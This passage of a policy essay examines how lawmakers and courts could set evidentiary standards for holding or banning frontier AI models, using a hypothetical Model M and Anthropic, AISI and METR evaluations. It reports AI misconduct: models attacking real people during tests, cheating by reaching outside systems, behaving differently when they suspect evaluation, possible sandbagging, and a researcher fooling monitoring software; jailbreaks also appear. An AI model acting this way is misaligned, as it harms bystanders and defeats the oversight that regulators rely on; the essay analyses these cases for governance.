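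Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI strong protection. For Model M, a law written that way could let officials extend the hold to day 51 and then require them to go to court within 14 days and prove their case. If the judge had 60 days to decide, the developer would have an answer by day 125. A judge might still find that too slow for a product that could be out of date within a year.

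## What pre-release tests can prove

A judge deciding whether to keep Model M off the market would have at most a few months of test results, which describe what the model did under conditions the testers chose. The legal standards concern what happens after release, when other people decide how the model is used. To apply those standards to the test results, officials have to add their own estimates, and which estimates they need depends on the kind of finding.

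| Finding | How it might look for Model M | What officials still have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | It supplies a difficult step in a weapons task | How much this adds to other sources, and how many people would use it |
| The model tends to misbehave | It attacks computers outside the test, though nobody told it to | Whether it would do so in ordinary use, and whether anyone would stop it |
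| The safeguards fail | Two of five testers get past them | How many attackers have the skill and patience, and what they would gain |
| The testers couldn't settle the matter | Experts disagree about the results, or the test breaks | What a better test would probably find |

### Dangerous abilities

Testers are probably best at measuring abilities. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average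 of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. This uncertainty matters less because attackers can keep trying. At a 30 percent success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The difference between the simulated network and a real one is a bigger problem. Nobody was defending AISI's network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. An official who feared for the power grid would have to rely on expert judgment to answer that question.

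If a law depends on how much danger a release adds, officials also need to compare the model with its rivals. The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack.

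Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily checked software projects in the world.

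A seven-month lead also limits what a prohibition could achieve, since other developers would probably catch up. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the cybersecurity agencies of the US and four allies no longer think anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users. Still, companies can fix a lot of software in seven months.

Failing to find an ability in a model proves less than finding one. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, but cautioned that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer network. Epoch AI later noted that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April had completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It also found that some early comparisons had used a weaker version of the model. A statute should therefore require testers to record which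 version they tested and how much effort they put in.

Even if a test correctly measures a model's ability, the model may pose little danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined whether Anthropic's models were speeding up AI research. METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. If a statute had made crossing that threshold a ground for prohibition, officials could have blocked models that METR thought posed little danger.

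### Bad behavior

A model that works on its own can cause harm that no user asked for. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers got similar results from other companies' models.

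Good behavior is harder to prove, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested, and new AI models often do suspect this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

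A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and a model that suspects a test may behave just as well without one. But a model that behaves well only when observed would also pass, so officials can't tell from a pass which kind of model they have. They would need to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

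Bad behavior in a test is still good evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation when its targets were real. Behavioral tests can therefore be more useful to a government trying to prove danger than to a developer trying to prove safety.

METR's October review of another part of Anthropic's risk report gives an idea of how much a developer can prove. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because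 Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light, since the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. But their answer shows why the standard of proof matters. A best guess that the risk is low roughly meets the preponderance standard, while confidently ruling out misalignment is closer to clear and convincing proof. A developer that had to prove safety might win under the first standard and lose under the second with the same report. The argument that risk is low because a model's abilities are limited will also get weaker with each more capable model.

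To estimate the harm from a bad tendency, officials also need to know whether anyone would catch the model in time. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR (2026) still thought this would be very hard for current models, because software that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. That assumes models write their plans down, but AISI found in December that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

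### Failed safeguards

Almost any safeguard fails against a good enough attacker. In 2025, British government testers bypassed the safeguards on every system they tested, although the time they needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. If a successful bypass were enough to justify a prohibition, officials could prohibit almost any model on the market.

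A jailbreak finding is more useful if it includes the attacker's skill, how long the attack took and what the attacker got. Anthropic designed its 2025 weapons safeguards to stop people from repeatedly extracting long chains of advice, and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. A tester who extracted one well-known chemical formula would not have shown that those safeguards had failed. In the June dispute over Fable 5, the two sides disagreed about how much harm the jailbreak made possible.

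A small number of failed attacks is weak evidence that a model's safeguards will stop ordinary attackers. Three of Model M's five testers failed to get past its safeguards, but even if more than 60 percent of ordinary attackers could succeed, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing three failures in a row. Officials would need about 30 failures and no successes to be similarly confident that the success rate was below 10 percent, and about 300 to be confident that it was below 1 percent. AI agents could run many of these attempts cheaply, but officials would then have to judge how closely an AI agent resembles a human attacker, such as a patient biology student.

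Unless the developer wants to publish the weights, it can often fix a failed safeguard before the hold ends. The testers can then repeat the attack on the repaired version.

### Inconclusive results

AISI accidentally made one hacking evaluation impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI couldn't learn from this test how well the model hacked, but it did learn that the model behaved in a worrying way. AISI also treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts.

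A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on a December 2025 AISI report, explains that models could sometimes hide their abilities when testers told them to, but that AISI had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that the company's models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

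Better access to a developer's data doesn't always produce a clear answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers. Even if a judge read the redacted evidence in private, outside experts couldn't check the judge's conclusion.

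Sometimes nobody knows how to run the right test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Officials who had to give a probability anyway would rely on what they believed before the test, based on evidence such as how similar models had turned out.

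### The "cannot rule out" rule

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and had to decide what to do about an inconclusive result. The company's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

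Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model but not for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards. These included filters on dangerous questions and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic said it might remove these safeguards if further study showed the model was below the threshold.

Under this rule, inconclusive evidence counts against the developer, much as it would if the developer had to prove safety. But customers still got Opus 4 on launch day, and a mistake would mainly have meant that the filters sometimes blocked a harmless question. A statute that prohibited a model on the same evidence would be far harsher.

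The rule became harder to apply as models improved. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that it was difficult to be confident of this. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, relies more on written arguments about risk than on fixed safety levels. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the weapons safeguards it adopted in 2025. It also recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. But Anthropic won't commit to following all its industry-wide recommendations alone, because it thinks rivals with weaker protections would then determine the pace of AI development. In its risk reports, Anthropic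 also considers whether a model's benefits justify the risks, which brings the policy closer to the "unreasonable risk" test in drug law.

Critics see this as a retreat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. GovAI, a research center, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep in practice, but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. A company can rewrite its own policy, so a legislature that wants a lasting "cannot rule out" rule has to enact one.

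### When a developer takes precautions

Suppose Model M's developer adopts similar safeguards and writes that it can't rule out that the model could help with weapons. Officials could fairly cite that admission as an unresolved finding, but they shouldn't treat the precaution as proof of danger. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it didn't know whether Opus 4 needed them. A developer that expected to lose its release date for doing the same would have a reason to test less or avoid putting its doubts in writing.

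US evidence law has a comparable rule for accidents. If a customer falls on a shop's broken stair and the shop then repairs it, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops the customer from using the repair to prove negligence. The customer can still use the repair for some other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible if the shop denies it. The rule covers only measures that come after an injury, so an AI statute would need its own version for precautions taken before release.

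That protection should cover the decision to add a safeguard but not the test results that prompted it. Otherwise, a developer could keep an alarming result from officials by putting it in a memo that recommends a new filter. The developer should also be able to cite the safeguard in its favor if it has evidence that the safeguard works.

### Two conclusions from weak tests

The day-51 results on Model M would probably give officials reasonable grounds for concern, but they would not show that a catastrophe was likely or let the developer prove safety to a clear and convincing standard. To find an unreasonable and significant risk, officials would also need estimates that testing the model cannot provide, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

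Some people conclude that the law should set a low threshold. If proof of danger will nearly always be missing when the hold ends, a demanding threshold would stop the government from acting even on a model that later turned out to be disastrous. Others conclude that a government with weak evidence shouldn't keep a useful product from millions of people.

Part of this disagreement is about which errors the tests make. A test can miss dangerous models or flag harmless ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 16 of them.

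| False alarms among harmless models | Models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 114 | 14 percent |
| 1 percent | About 26 | About 62 percent |

If the government had to show that a model was more likely than not dangerous, it would lose every case that rested on the less accurate test alone. If officials could block every model it flagged, they would stop 98 harmless models along with the 16 dangerous ones. With the more accurate test, the government could meet the more-likely-than-not standard and would stop about 10 harmless models. If missed dangers are the main problem, the case for a low threshold is stronger, because officials who wait for a flag will let too many dangerous models through.

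Researchers could measure both kinds of error by secretly altering some models to have a dangerous ability or a bad habit, giving them to testers along with unaltered models, and counting the testers' mistakes. They could measure how much a model adds to what people can do by comparing people who have it with people who don't on harmless stand-in tasks. Agencies could also record how often a few more weeks of testing changed the result. If the extra weeks rarely changed it, there would be less reason to hold models on inconclusive findings.

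Comparing what happens after many releases with the testers' predictions would also help. Skeptics pointed out to Epoch AI's readers that GPT-5.5 had launched without a cyber catastrophe, but that single result was unsurprising. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for such a comparison, so researchers would have to study failed attempts. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of AI help with biology and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Outside researchers would learn more if they could compare those attempts with the pre-release tests.

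The current US framework makes it hard to collect this evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for hacking ability and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the standard. Their staff could hold the necessary clearances, so they could count the test's errors without the government having to publish the test.

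## Should the standard rise as a hold grows longer

The same test results could support both a three-week extension for Model M and an order that permanently keeps it off the market. A legislature could require the same finding for both, or require a stronger finding as the restriction gets longer. Existing laws differ. UK authorities need stronger grounds to withdraw a product than to suspend it, while the FDA can terminate a drug trial on the same risk finding that justifies a hold. The FRONTIER Act would require a new finding at each renewal but would not raise the standard.

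### Sharing the risk of error

The best-known legal argument for a rising standard comes from *Addington v. Texas* (1979). In 1975, Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a state psychiatric hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous, so the jury had to predict what he might do. The US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence so that he wouldn't share the risk of a mistake equally with the state. The ruling covered only indefinite commitment, although Texas also had a procedure for temporary commitment.

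The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *In re Winship* (1970), a juvenile case. It agreed that it would be unfair to imprison someone for years on evidence only strong enough to win a civil lawsuit.

This reasoning applies to AI only in part. The Court raised the standard in *Addington* because a wrongly confined patient could lose far more than the state could. A developer whose AI is wrongly held mostly loses money, while a mistaken release might kill thousands of people, so the same comparison could favor a lower standard. The Court also refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatry is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard. A standard for prohibiting an AI would have the same problem if no pre-release test could satisfy it.

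Another part of the opinion better supports tightening the standard over time. The Court worried less about mistaken commitments because doctors, relatives and friends would have continuous opportunities to get them corrected. A mistaken order against an AI model, however, gets harder to correct each month, because if officials lift it after a year, the developer gets back an outdated product.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the leaded-gasoline case, the D.C. Circuit held that the severity of the harm also matters. The worse the harm, the less likely it has to be before EPA can act. The court voted five to four to reject the Ethyl Corporation's argument that EPA could act only if harm was probable.

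The court also discussed a case in which the strength of the evidence affected the remedy. The Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. According to an unproved medical theory, swallowing the fibers caused cancer. In 1975, another appeals court ordered the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the danger was somewhat remote. EPA likewise reduced lead in gasoline over five years instead of banning it outright.

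Pesticide law had done the opposite, setting a stricter test for temporary suspension than for permanent cancellation. To suspend a pesticide while it decided whether to cancel the product's registration, EPA needed a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that the process would take. For DDT, "potentially great dangers" were enough to justify cancellation. Suspension probably had the stricter test because it took effect before the full proceedings had finished. A high standard can therefore make up for a hasty procedure as well as for a long restriction.

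### The break-even probability

Simple arithmetic shows when a longer restriction needs better evidence. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model leads to a particular harm, and *H* the size of that harm. A restriction costs the developer and its customers *C* and prevents a share *e* of the harm, usually less than 100 percent because some attackers will find another model.

The restriction prevents an expected harm of *p* × *e* × *H*. It is worth its cost if this is more than *C*, so the break-even probability is:

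*p* = *C* / (*eH*)

In an invented example, a model might help hackers do $10 billion of damage, and keeping it off the market costs $2 million a day at first. Either of two extensions would prevent half the damage by giving companies time to fix their software. A prohibition would also prevent half, because half the attackers would use a different model.

| Restriction | Cost | Break-even probability if the harm is $10 billion | Break-even probability if the harm is $1 billion |
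|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day extension | $60 million | 1.2% | 12% |
| 90-day extension | $180 million | 3.6% | 36% |
| Prohibition | $3 billion | 60% | None |

If the harm is only $1 billion, the prohibition costs $3 billion and prevents at most $500 million of damage, so it isn't worth imposing even if the harm is certain.

Officials apply the same rule throughout the table, yet they need a probability 50 times higher for the prohibition than for the shorter extension, so a single rule can require more evidence for a longer restriction. A legislature could leave the comparison to officials, as drug law does with the word "unreasonable", or write fixed steps into the statute. Fixed steps will be wrong for some models, but a judge can check them much faster than a cost estimate.

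The break-even figure is a probability of harm, so it belongs in the threshold finding. *Addington* is about the standard of proof. A legislature could raise either the threshold or the standard of proof, but if it raised both because long restrictions cause large losses, it would count those losses twice.

### What another month of testing is worth

An extension can be worthwhile even if the delay itself prevents no harm, because the testers may learn something. This matters most for biological risks, because hospitals can do little to prepare for a new disease in a month, while companies can fix a lot of software in that time.

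Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model's safeguards will fail and cause the $10 billion harm. A prohibition would prevent $500 million of expected harm at a cost of $3 billion, so officials who had to decide today should allow the release. But suppose a 30-day extension would let them run a test that catches such a failure four times out of five and gives no false alarms. They would have an 8 percent chance of discovering that the harm was coming. If they did, a prohibition would prevent $5 billion of damage for $3 billion, a net gain of $2 billion. An 8 percent chance of that gain is worth $160 million, more than the extension's $60 million cost. If the test caught only one failure in twenty, it would be worth $10 million, and the extension would cost more than it was worth.

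Repeating the test after a clean result is worth much less. Only about a 2.2 percent chance of failure remains, so a second, equally good test would be worth about $35 million but still cost $60 million. This drop in value is probably the best reason to demand more from officials each time they extend a hold. An inconclusive first result is different, because a better test might still settle the question.

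The value of gathering more information does less to justify a prohibition than a temporary hold. Test results are valuable if they can change a later decision, and a prohibition is meant to be the final decision. Testers could keep studying the model, but if they cleared it a year later, the developer might not be able to sell it. Keeping the model from everyone also stops officials from learning how often real users try to misuse it.

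### The case for one standard

Time alone doesn't make a model safer. If officials think on day 30 that releasing a model carries a 3 percent chance of disaster, and still think so on day 120, a rising standard could force them to allow a release that they were right to block three months earlier. The developer's past losses don't justify this, since releasing the model won't recover them.

The arithmetic can also support keeping the same standard as a hold grows longer. Suppose the $10 billion harm would be spread evenly over the ten months before rivals match the model, so each month of delay prevents a tenth of it. A one-month extension costs $60 million and breaks even at 6 percent. A three-month extension costs three times as much and prevents three times as much harm, so it also breaks even at 6 percent.

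In practice, the costs of a hold probably grow faster than its benefits. A customer may wait three weeks for a model, but after six months will have signed a contract with another developer. Meanwhile, each extra month prevents less harm as other developers release similar models and testers start to run out of useful questions. Officials should therefore need a higher probability of harm to extend a hold the longer it has lasted.

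Obsolete models are an awkward exception. Keeping one off the market does little harm, so the formula would let officials renew the order on very weak evidence. But the model may be obsolete because of their earlier orders, and a statute shouldn't make renewal easier because of a delay that officials caused.

### Harms without a price

The formula also requires an estimate of the harm, which may not exist. If officials treat the possible harm as unlimited, the break-even probability is zero and they can prohibit any model that might conceivably cause a disaster. The D.C. Circuit addressed this problem in a footnote in *Ethyl*, writing that its reasoning "must be confined to reasonable limits". It cited an earlier case about a new nuclear reactor, in which the court had found the worst kind of accident so unlikely that regulators needed to give its effects only minimal consideration.

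A minimum probability would avoid this problem, but it would also exclude some serious risks. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth has an expected toll of about 8,000 lives, yet it would fall below a legal minimum of one in a thousand. A drafter could instead require evidence of a specific way the release might lead to the disaster, which would rule out pure speculation without excluding every small chance.

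More often, experts will have a range of figures. If their estimates of the damage from an attack run from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the $3 billion prohibition could be unjustifiable at any probability under the lowest estimate but justified at 0.6 percent under the highest. Officials should then publish the range and say whether their decision would change within it.

US agencies routinely put a dollar value on lives when they write safety rules, generally above $10 million for each life saved. At $10 million a life, an attack that kills 10,000 people is a $100 billion harm, and the prohibition breaks even at 6 percent. But this calculation treats a loss to a company's shareholders as interchangeable with a stranger's death, which many people reasonably refuse to do.

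Giving deaths extra weight is one answer, but the same weight should then apply to patients the model could have saved. The arithmetic is still a useful check, because an official who wants to prohibit the model over a 0.1 percent risk would have to explain why each death should count for 60 times the usual figure.

### How soon a held model goes out of date

Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a leading model can lose its lead. It went on sale on June 9, 2026, and export controls kept it offline from June 12 to July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By early August, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run and better at many tasks. Fable 5 was therefore offline for at least a third of the time before its own maker overtook it.

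Competitors soon followed. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released new models within 72 hours in September, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that by mid-October developers could also use Google's Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of Fable 5.1's price. Fable 5.2 was out by November.

Suppose the government had stopped Fable 5 on its launch day with a 45-day provisional order, followed by a single 90-day order. The restriction would have ended on October 22. Officials would never have renewed the 90-day order or called it a prohibition, but by then customers could have chosen GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5 might still have sold, because some businesses keep using older models that are cheap or familiar, but it would no longer have been a leading model.

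The benefit of holding a model also shrinks as rivals catch up. The newsletter Smol AI reports that a rival model, K3, matched or beat Fable 5 on some coding benchmarks. A hacker who couldn't get Fable 5 could have used K3 instead, unless K3's safeguards were at least as good.

Officials can easily miss this if they judge each extension separately. Twelve 30-day extensions at $2 million a day cost $720 million. If together they prevent half of a $10 billion harm, the break-even probability for the whole year is 14.4 percent. But an official who assumes that each extension will prevent half the harm will calculate a break-even probability of 1.2 percent every time, and by the end of the year will have counted the same benefit twelve times.

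To prevent this, a statute could require officials to add up the costs and benefits from the first day of the hold. It could also treat any further order as a prohibition once the total time on hold reached a fixed limit. Judging by Fable 5, even a 90-day limit would be fairly generous to officials, since Opus 5 arrived in under two months.

### Secrecy orders and yearly renewals

US patent law limits how long a secrecy order lasts but does not raise the standard for renewing it. The rules are in the US Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, which comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defense agency decides that publishing an invention would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. The order can last for one year, and the commissioner must renew it for another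 year each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy.

The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the agency doesn't need a stronger reason to renew a secrecy order in the tenth year than in the second. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) notes that most orders are "renewed year after year". According to patent office figures in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year. It lifted 40, fewer than one in 150 of those in effect when the year began, and it had lifted none in fiscal 2021.

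De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied 2,121 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 for which the government eventually lifted the order. The orders lasted 4.1 years on average, and the longest lasted 23. The most common length was one year, so many ended quickly. The study couldn't include orders that were still in effect, so the average for all orders is probably longer.

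The study also measured how secrecy affected other inventors, by counting how often later patents cited the earlier patents on which the secret inventions had built. When an order lasted at least three years, those citations fell by about 40 percent compared with similar patents, and they hadn't recovered five years after the secret patent came out. An estimate of the harm from holding an AI model should likewise include the loss of what other people would have built with it. Some of that loss may remain after officials lift the hold.

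Secrecy orders aren't a close match for AI holds. They often cover radar or explosives, which can stay dangerous for decades, and many of the inventions come from military contractors that can still sell to the government. None of the new orders in fiscal 2024 applied to private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. Long renewals would hurt an AI developer with millions of ordinary customers much more.

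Under the Act, an order issued during a declared national emergency stays in effect until six months after the emergency ends. The United States has had at least one such emergency in effect since 1979, so a literal reading would make the one-year limit almost meaningless. However, de Rassenfosse and colleagues describe orders as lasting a year at a time. An AI statute with a similar exception would have the same weakness.

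The Act also lets inventors claim compensation for damage caused by an order. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of the amount it considers just. Having to pay even part of the damage gives the agency a reason to check whether it still needs the order.

### Alternatives to a ban

A prohibition can be better than an unrestricted release and still be the wrong choice. Suppose that, in the $10 billion example, limiting the model to vetted users would cost $600 million and prevent 40 percent of the harm. The limited release would then break even at a 15 percent probability of harm. The prohibition would cost another $2.4 billion and prevent only another 10 percent of the harm, worth at most $1 billion. Officials should therefore choose the limited release even if they are certain that the harm would occur. They would miss this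 if they compared the prohibition only with a full release.

AI companies already use limited releases. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, access to Mythos in April so they could protect their software. GovConWire reports that US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure were the first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 after the June export controls.

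A limited release of a hacking model may prevent more harm than a prohibition, because defenders can use the model to find flaws before attackers do. The case for limited release is weaker when a model could help someone make biological weapons, since vetted laboratories can't protect people from a pathogen the way engineers fix software. In either case, an attacker might steal a vetted user's password. Officials could also favor friendly companies when choosing users, and a limited release with no end date is a prohibition for everyone else. A statute should require published criteria for joining and a date by which officials must widen access or make a new finding.

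Another option is to let everyone use the model under conditions, such as monitoring for misuse or keeping the weights private. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

Conditions have drawbacks too. Filters can block harmless questions, although a developer can often improve them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced such mistakes. Officials should be able to relax a condition as easily as they imposed it.

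The patent office can issue three types of secrecy order, which differ in strictness, according to the Federal Register (2025). The mildest generally lets an inventor share technical information as long as this doesn't break export-control rules. It accounted for 145 of the 356 new orders in fiscal 2024.

The terms for lifting an order also need to be specific. A developer has to guess what would satisfy "until the safeguards are adequate," but its engineers can work toward a target such as safeguards that withstand five week-long attacks by biology graduates.

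An order could also end when people can get the same dangerous help from other models, since it would then prevent almost nothing. But one careless release could then free every other developer from restrictions. Officials could require a fresh review at that point instead of lifting the order automatically.

These alternatives also make a rising standard less risky. If officials still see a 3 percent chance of disaster on day 120, they could lose the power to hold the whole model but still be able to restrict its most dangerous uses.

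### A cheaper hold for Model M

Suppose, using invented figures, that on day 28 officials think there is an even chance that ordinary attackers could get past Model M's safeguards. If they can, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which at $10 million a life is an expected harm of $100 million. The whole model is worth $3 billion to the developer and its customers, and its biology features account for $50 million of that. Switching off those features would prevent 80 percent of the harm.

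A prohibition would cost 30 times the expected harm, even if the safeguards were certain to fail. A full extension would also cost more than it is worth. Suppose three weeks of tests would show whether the safeguards work, and there is a 50% chance that they don't. If they don't, officials would switch off the biology features, which would prevent $80 million of expected harm at a cost of $50 million. The tests are therefore worth about $15 million, but holding the whole model for those 21 days would cost $42 million.

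Keeping only the biology features off during the tests would cost less than $1 million. The developer could release the rest of Model M on day 31 and add the biology features on day 51 if the safeguards worked. Valuing the deaths ten times as highly wouldn't change this choice, because the partial hold blocks most of the same dangerous help for about a sixtieth of the cost.

This wouldn't work if the developer wanted to publish the weights. Officials would then need to find out how much Model M would add to the help attackers can already get. In the meantime, the developer could sell access to the restricted version.

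The cheaper hold could also last longer on the same evidence. Leaving the biology features off for a year would cost about as much as holding the whole model for six days. If a statute raised the standard based only on the number of days, officials would need much stronger evidence for the year-long restriction, even though the economic damage would be about the same.
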